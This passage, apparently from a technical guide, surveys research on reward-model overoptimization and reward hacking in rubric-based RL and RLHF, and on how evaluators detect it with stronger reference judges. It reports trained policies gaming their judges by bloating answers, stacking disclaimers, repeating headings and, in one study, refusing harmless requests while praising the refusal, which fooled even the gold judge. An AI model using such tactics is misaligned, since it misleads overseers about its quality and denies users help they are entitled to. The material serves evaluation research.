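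More training data for the proxy also helps. Gao's proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved beyond that, but Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, based on experiments with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, but for the larger ones √(log M) fit significantly better.

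Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold scores among responses, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra KL raises this limit only until K reaches the second term, which depends on the data. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that term from 7.1 to 13.3, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and did not train one. Since RL uses KL much less efficiently, the resulting KL budgets may not suit an RL run.

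The evidence on policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the proxy-gold gap was nearly the same. In Raychev's experiments with reasoning judges, an 8B policy peaked around step 130 and a 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. With answer-only judges, larger policies did better. A large policy may reach the same KL in fewer steps, so these results don't directly contradict Gao's. But they mean that a number of steps that is safe for a small policy may be too many for a large one.

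Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Their 1B model overoptimized almost at once, while their 6.9B model overoptimized much less. But in DPO the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model.

In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but not a higher gold score. The researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues tested five strengths of a similar constraint and got the highest gold rating from the weakest. That is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping if their runs ended before the gold rating peaked, but it also shows that a strong penalty can reduce quality while the proxy is still a good guide.

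### Noise, and errors among the best responses

The simplest account of overoptimization is that the proxy score equals the gold score plus random error. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score then favors responses that are good, but also responses with lucky errors. Call the gold score X, the error Z and the proxy score X̂ = X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that

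E[X | X̂ = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The left side is the average gold score among responses with proxy score x. Suppose X and Z both have mean zero, with variances 1 and 0.5. The fraction is then 2/3, so a proxy score of 3 goes with an average gold score of 2, and a proxy score of 6 with an average of 4. The gap between the scores doubles from 1 to 2, but the average gold score also doubles.

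The fraction is positive whenever the gold score varies, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Noise of this kind can make the gains smaller than they look, but it can't make quality fall. To show a decline, the evaluator therefore has to see the gold score drop, because the proxy-gold gap can widen without one.

The gold score did drop in the experiments, so something else must have caused it. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even beyond the point where it helps. They think this resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a proxy omits attributes that matter.

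Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why errors about the best responses do the most damage. They assume that gold and proxy scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the starting policy's responses. Ideal RL with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the probability of a response with proxy score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). The top tenth of responses by proxy score makes up 15% of the trained policy's output when β = 1 and 63% when β = 0.1, where the KL is still only 1.3. A proxy that misranks only the best responses can therefore look fine early in training and fail later.

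Rubrics have a particular weakness here, because an excellent response and a merely very good one may meet all the same criteria and tie.

### Comparing reward designs

A rehearsal lets a developer try several rewards against the same gold score before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues did this for rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also served as the gold judge, comparing the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B. Since one model filled both roles, a poor result can't come from the rubric writer and the judge using different standards. It has to come from a later step, such as the rubric leaving out something the judge takes into account, or the smaller model that graded responses during training misapplying the rubric.

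A model trained with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone won 21.7% of comparisons on health questions. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of responses and add criteria that told them apart. Using one pair from a weaker model raised the win rate only to 22.4%, but using four pairs of varied, very good responses raised it to 34.4%. On finance questions, replacing the prompt-only rubrics with the four-pair rubrics raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%. The health model also improved from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a benchmark that uses rubrics written by experts, so the gain didn't only reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

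Another approach is to combine several proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons in some experiments, because human raters often disagree. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the average
- the lowest of the five, so that one model's mistaken enthusiasm can't raise the reward
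- the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes responses the models disagree about

In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold score didn't fall with either of the two cautious combinations, even with mislabeled data. The plain average did overoptimize on the mislabeled data. In RL, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only alongside a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

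There may be no fall up to n = 12,500 only because the peak lies at a larger n. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites a result that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and similar methods. Testing larger values of n takes a lot of computing time. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor to produce and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

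An ensemble also can't help when its members share a blind spot, such as a quality that played no part in the labels.

Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds would add b d log k to the final gold score if a and b stay the same and the distances in d add up across rounds. For the RL example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a score of 1.79, which seems implausibly large.

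Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7B gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive, though most of the improvement had come by the third round. Some overoptimization always remained. Keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting from the original policy each round worked best. When each round continued from the last policy, as Gao's calculation assumes, a policy that had already overoptimized did not recover. The experiment doesn't test that calculation directly, because each round ran for a fixed number of steps whether or not the gold score had peaked.

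Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, a mismatch that was not fully visible in the averages.

### Composite rewards

Most of these experiments use a single learned score as the proxy. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a weighted sum of two scores to train GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One score, METEOR, measures how closely the words match a reference reply, and the other measures whether the reply has the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold score is an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, none of which the reward includes. This experiment comes closest of these rehearsals to a composite reward with unchecked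 qualities.

The researchers first trained on each component alone. Both times the gold score rose and then fell, and they call the component's value where the fall began its "proxy point". They then fit a surface to the gold score as a function of both components. The surface peaked at different values from the two proxy points, because the components are correlated and raising one affects the other.

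In the health example, the gold score might peak when the rubric score reaches 0.65, while the answer check is still worth improving. A training chart of the sum would not show this, so the evaluator should record each component separately. The evaluator should also test the components together, because the safe value for one can depend on the other.

Moskovitz and colleagues also used the proxy points as training targets. Their best-performing method kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each component to equal its proxy point. During training, a component's weight rose when its score was below the target and fell when it was above, and the weight could become negative. The method reached a higher gold score than fixed weights did and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse,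 and targets from the joint surface worked better than the separate ones.

The experiment was small, with an old model and only two components. Finding the targets took several runs and repeated access to the gold score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a reward model based on a language model, and again locates the proxy point by plotting against a gold model. But it uses only one reward, so it doesn't test whether the joint points behave the same way in larger models.

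### What a rehearsal can establish

To rehearse for an unchecked quality, the evaluator can include that quality in the gold score and leave it out of the reward. For the health model, the gold score might weight the existing reward at 60% and concision at 40%. With the invented figures from earlier, this gold score falls from 0.63 to 0.56 while the reward rises. Because the evaluator knows the decline is there, they can check whether the planned measurements detect it, how many prompts this takes, and how long after the peak it happens. Alternatively, the evaluator can build a known bias into the training judge.

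A rehearsal can also show the shape of the curve and which of several reward designs can be optimized longest before the gold score falls. The ranking of designs is likely to carry over to a real run better than the exact values. The constants a and b depend on the proxy, its data and the optimizer, so a peak at a KL of 20 in rehearsal does not show that a real run is safe up to 20. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which their own models could not do.

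Most importantly, a rehearsal doesn't measure the difference between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. A gold judge can also overrate the output of the policy it is grading. Raychev's gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs written by people, but this doesn't show how well it judges stories from a heavily optimized policy. In one of the experiments, 94% of the stories at the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. The gold model compared stories two at a time, so it couldn't detect that hundreds of them opened identically. The researchers found this by checking the saved stories for repeated text.

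## Regrading checkpoints with stronger judges

In a real run, a reference judge's score replaces the rehearsal's gold score. The reference judge can be a much better model than the training judge because it grades only a few hundred responses per checkpoint, while the training judge has to grade every response the policy writes during training.

### The procedure

1. Before training starts, the evaluator sets aside a fixed set of prompts. Prompts from another source, with their own rubrics, make a harder test, because the policy never trained on those criteria.
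2. The evaluator saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each checkpoint writes a response to every prompt under the same sampling settings, and the evaluator stores the responses.
3. The training judge grades the stored responses against the rubric, which gives the proxy score.
4. A reference judge from another model family grades the same responses with the same rubric, weights and instructions, which gives the gold score.
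5. The reference judge compares each response with the untrained model's response to the same prompt, this time without the rubric. It grades every pair in both orders, because judges can favor whichever response comes first.

Only the judge changes between steps 3 and 4, so a growing gap points to misjudged criteria. Step 5 keeps the same judge but removes the rubric, so a reversed preference points to something the rubric leaves out or weighs badly. This second comparison isolates the rubric's effect less well, because the judge's remaining instructions contain a standard of their own.

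The reference judge should come from a different model family than the training judge because related models may share preferences. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a medical model with a Doubao judge, then graded its responses with another Doubao model and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On criteria like those used in training, scores rose by 17.7 points under the Doubao grader and 5.5 under DeepSeek. On criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, scores fell by 8.2 points under the Doubao grader and 28.1 under DeepSeek.

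### Two training judges and one panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used this design to compare a cheap training judge with a more accurate, more expensive one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection generated by language models. In each field they ran the same training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference.

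The two training judges were chosen by having several models grade the untrained model's responses to 1,000 prompts per field and comparing their verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The figures are percentages of all criteria.

| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Accepts what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
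| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

These figures differ from the usual error rates, which divide by the number of criteria the panel rejected or accepted. For example, if the panel rejected 70% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 15% of the rejected criteria.

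The panel stands in for experts, so the researchers checked it against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to getting "met" and "not met" right. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. So when the panel disagrees with GPT-4o-mini, the panel is more likely to be right, but this test gives little reason to trust it over GPT-OSS-120B. The experts had also graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to satisfy these rubrics.

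### The exploitation rate

A rising proxy score mixes real improvement with credit that the policy doesn't deserve. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. Their exploitation rate at checkpoint t is

E(t) = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

where the sums run over all criteria for all evaluation prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met at checkpoint t but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it at checkpoint t, and 0 otherwise.

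Here is an invented count for one response to a question about a painkiller:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, this checkpoint | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main side effect | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Gives the dose and the daily maximum | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Warns about alcohol | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 | Met | Met | 0 |

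The first three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 9. The panel unanimously rejects only the dose criterion, so the rate is 4/9, or 44%. With a majority vote, the alcohol warning would count too, and the rate would be 6/9, or 67%. The urgent-care criterion doesn't count because its credit isn't new, even though it is the most heavily weighted mistake in the table.

The researchers measured the rate every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per field. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

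A rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level. Each checkpoint writes new responses, so a lenient judge would give some false new credits even if the policy had stopped changing. The rate can also rise without any increase in the number of false credits, because genuine improvements are running out, so it needs to be read alongside the gold score.

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The policy therefore still met more of the rubric than at the start, despite the high exploitation rate. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of the gain, although the paper states 25%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was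 still 0.316 at step 450.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asked for two things, or a certain number of items, and the judge gave credit for fewer.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge inferred a claim or an explanation that the response never gave.
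- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepted a related idea, or any text on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge. Both judges made all three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, which changed little over training. The study also used the policy's own probabilities to derive a warning signal that helps date the onset.

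### Grading without the rubric

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B looked healthy by these measures, because the panel's score rose along with the training judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the final checkpoint's responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it, which is the reversal mentioned earlier. On the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the shares were 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those 432, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

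The judges without the rubric also rated five qualities and gave an overall score, all from 1 to 7. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with the same starting model, rubric collection and rating instructions, but with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and with GPT-5.4 as the only rater. The table shows the medical ratings from both experiments before and after training.

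| Quality | Mahmoud and colleagues | Change | Ryu and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.83 → 5.34 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.90 → 3.77 | −1.13 |
| Concision | 5.71 → 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.58 → 1.14 | −4.44 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.95 → 4.05 | −1.90 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.46 → 4.98 | −0.48 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | −1.02 | 4.94 → 3.29 | −1.65 |

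In the repeat, the trained model won 3.1% of medical comparisons and 38.6% of science comparisons. Its medical responses had grown from about 2,400 to 9,200 characters. When asked whether allergies can cause a cough, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered again more than once, at greater length.

The drop in concision is hard to dispute, but the drop in factual correctness is partly a result of how the judges measured it. Their instructions define the scale by the number of errors: a 7 means none, a 5 means one or two, and a 1 means five or more. A response three times as long will usually contain more errors even if the share of false claims stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues' figures suggest that this happened. As responses met more of the criteria that require content, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims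 that were incorrect did not (−0.01). More errors still matter to a patient who reads the whole answer, but the rating doesn't show that a larger share of the model's claims were false.

The instructions also say that a list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. So grading "without the rubric" means grading with a different, much shorter rubric that gives weight to concision and accuracy. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but another could produce a different winner.

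The result also depends on the prompts. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of comparisons that weren't ties. Training with a better judge also made the decline smaller. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B (this differs slightly from the table's figure, apparently because GPT-5.4 alone gave these ratings). In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

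Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration with only one random seed, so their study can't show how much the result would vary between runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports results across three seeds and four fields, using two judge models to compare responses without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's response in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. In writing and dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model's responses.

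On science answers, the two judges disagreed almost completely. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1.2% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek treating the trained model's extra completeness as worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. When DeepSeek graded the same answers on one quality at a time, the trained model almost never passed a criterion against redundancy, while the untrained model passed it 35% to 42% of the time. An evaluator who recorded only DeepSeek's choice of winner would have missed the redundancy. It is safer to collect a rating for each quality and to use at least two judges from different families.

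### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

To find out why the rubric favored worse responses, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require leaving something out, such as a false statement or an invented detail, made up 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither class.

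This imbalance makes sense because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but can't list every way an answer might be false, bloated or off the point.

During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add one to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses that met more presence criteria than their prompt's average across checkpoints also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such relationship for absence criteria. HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of its weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, which may be one reason the decline on its prompts was smaller.

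All of this is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They proposed changing the weights as a test, and Ryu and colleagues later did so by having a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria and then training again. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test set, and it fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against false content, raised the win rate to only 4.3% on the medical test set but to 18.5% on HealthBench.

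Another change worked much better. Ryu and colleagues split each response into sentences and measured the share that were both necessary and correct. They combined this share with the rubric score so that a high value on one could not make up for a very low value on the other. The model trained on this combined reward won 68.0% of medical comparisons. This supports the idea that the original reward left out something important, although the new reward measures nearly the same things the judges' instructions emphasize.

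The way a reward combines criteria matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the untrained medical model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, and that ordinary rubric training lowered this to 26.0. When the same criteria were grouped, with their wording unchanged, and a response earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, the score after training was 34.9. The imbalance between presence and absence in a rubric is therefore a useful warning sign but only part of the explanation, and correcting the weights alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

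### Regrading every 20 steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's responses to prompts from other sources. The medical evaluation used the 1,000 prompts in HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. The science evaluation used 368 prompts from the ResearchQA benchmark, after the researchers removed any that also appeared in training.

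They tracked four numbers:

- the gold score, from Claude
- the proxy-gold gap
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepts and Claude rejects
- the reward on the training prompts

The overclaim fraction, unlike the exploitation rate, includes old credits as well as new ones, so it measures how much false credit has built up.

In the medical run, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the average reward on the training prompts was 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run.

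Many developers who couldn't afford to train against a stronger judge can afford to regrade checkpoints with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.15 and $0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. If each grading takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Claude costs 2.4 cents per response, and grading 1,000 responses at each of 30 checkpoints costs $720. Training for 600 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step, requires about 307,000 gradings, which would cost about $7,400 with Claude and $320 with GPT-4o-mini.

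Dropout, the method that gives the paper its name, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. Within a step, all responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick for satisfying one criterion should raise the reward less reliably if that criterion is often missing. Removing about half the criteria raised the average gold score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores changed little. The science score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping similar criteria together gave somewhat better results.

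The medical gains are less certain than the science ones. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration once, but trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria removed. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The two dropout runs thus differed by 3.1 percentage points, which is more than the gain in the main medical experiment.

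### Whether a biased judge could explain the split

Yang and colleagues argue that the falling gold score is a sign of reward hacking rather than a biased judge. They reason that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. This is correct if both judges measure true quality plus a constant, because the two curves must then be parallel.

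Judges that mark criteria as met or not met don't usually err by a constant, though. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share f of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share m of met ones. If the true share of met criteria is q, the judge's score is

f + (1 − f − m)q

Suppose a lenient training judge has f = 0.2 and m = 0, and a strict reference judge has f = 0 and m = 0.4. If q doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the training judge's score rises from 0.44 to 0.68 and the reference judge's from 0.18 to 0.36. The gap grows from 0.26 to 0.32, although quality has doubled and neither judge has changed. So a widening gap is weak evidence of hacking here, as it was with random noise in a rehearsal. Scores that move in opposite directions are much stronger evidence, because both must move in the same direction as q as long as f + m is below 1 and the error rates are constant and equal for all criteria.

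However, the error rates may change as the responses change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a bias that depends on the response, plus noise. Under this model, a judge with a fixed preference can produce a curve that bends. Suppose a reference judge deducts 0.05 for every 1,000 characters, and responses grow from 2,000 to 6,000 characters while their true quality rises by 0.1. The deduction grows by 0.2, so the gold score falls by 0.1 even though the responses improved.

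Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, and they offer two further kinds of evidence. One is a breakdown by criterion, which shows that dropout helped most with demanding criteria, such as those asking for a comparison or a limitation. But Claude supplied those verdicts too, so they would contain the same errors. The other is the text itself. Late in the science run, every response from the policy without dropout reached the length limit, and the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This evidence doesn't depend on Claude's grades, and together with the size of the drop it makes a real decline in science very likely. The medical decline of about three points has less support.

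*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows a more direct test. The share of physicians' criteria that the Doubao judge accepted and DeepSeek rejected was 27.5% before training and between 44% and 46% afterward, depending on the seed. The judges' disagreement therefore changed with the policy, but this alone doesn't show which judge became less accurate. Both gave lower scores on these criteria after training, and so did GPT-5.6-luna, whose score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. The decline could be an illusion only if judges from three families had all become harsher toward the trained model's responses.

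They could have done so if all three penalized long responses. The researchers tested this by halving the maximum response length during training, which made the responses 42% shorter. DeepSeek's score on the physicians' criteria hardly changed, at 27.1 compared with 26.0. The shorter responses were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still have some effect, but a simple penalty per character can't account for most of the fall.

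## When the stronger judge is fooled too

Regrading only works if the reference judge detects when responses get worse. It may miss the decline because reinforcement learning favors responses that the training judge wrongly rewards, and many models make some of the same errors. Suppose responses actually meet 30% of the criteria throughout training, and the training judge wrongly rejects a constant 10% of those met criteria. If the policy learns to write responses that get the judge to accept 70% of unmet criteria instead of 10%, the score from the previous section's formula rises from 0.34 to 0.76 with no improvement in quality. If the reference judge makes the same errors on these responses, the proxy and gold scores rise together and the gap between them stays small.

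### A gold score that kept rising

This happened in an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. It was a rehearsal with an artificial gold standard, like Gao's:

1. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 9. Its instructions included a warning about responses crafted to win a high score. It supplied about 164,000 training examples.
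2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some learned to give a score directly. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then practiced with a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ the smaller judge's.
3. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.
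4. The training judge and the gold judge both scored the checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

When judges gave scores directly, the gold score rose and then fell, while most policies reached the maximum proxy score of 9. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. The researchers also tried four KL penalties with the largest judge, and none of those prevented the fall either.

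With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. On a chart of the two scores, this would look like a successful run.

The researchers then read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently refused harmless requests and added text endorsing the refusal. The gold judge rated these responses highly, and still did after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about this behavior.

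The deception also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts, mostly about software and math. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares responses in pairs, used similar tactics and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that another developer's model would have been fooled. The policies trained from the other two starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

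The table shows how well each of five training judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and how the gold score changed when policies trained against that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct scores | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct scores, using rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
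| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on ordinary text didn't predict what would happen under optimization, since the judge with the highest agreement still produced a fall and the one with the lowest didn't. The last two judges had both been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. A likely explanation is that they also picked up its weaknesses, so text that fooled them fooled the gold judge too. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because imitation may also have made the judges harder to fool in simpler ways.

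Raychev's story-writing experiment shows a similar pattern. Its gold judge answered without reasoning, and training judges that did the same gave higher peaks. In both studies, the more successful training judges resembled the gold judge. An evaluator should therefore check whether the training judge learned from the gold judge's outputs and, if so, choose another gold judge. Even then, a proxy-gold gap near zero can mean either that the responses are good or that both judges are wrong about them.

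### Mistakes that judges share

Judges can share blind spots even if neither learned from the other. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. The model then trained on its own verdicts. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured by a hidden check against the correct answers, stayed near 20%.

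Models that had no part in this training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterward. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. A strict panel, which passed an answer only if judges from three model families all accepted it, passed 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after.

Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge can overstate accuracy. If a is the true accuracy, F the share of wrong answers accepted and M the share of right answers rejected, the overstatement is

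(1 − a)F − aM

which can't exceed 1 − a. When the model could reason at length and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the overstatement was only 9 to 13 points. The same algebra applies to rubric criteria. If responses truly meet half of them, a judge can overstate the score by up to 50 points.

Panels also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

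k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even unanimous verdicts were only 90.9% accurate. People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

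More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

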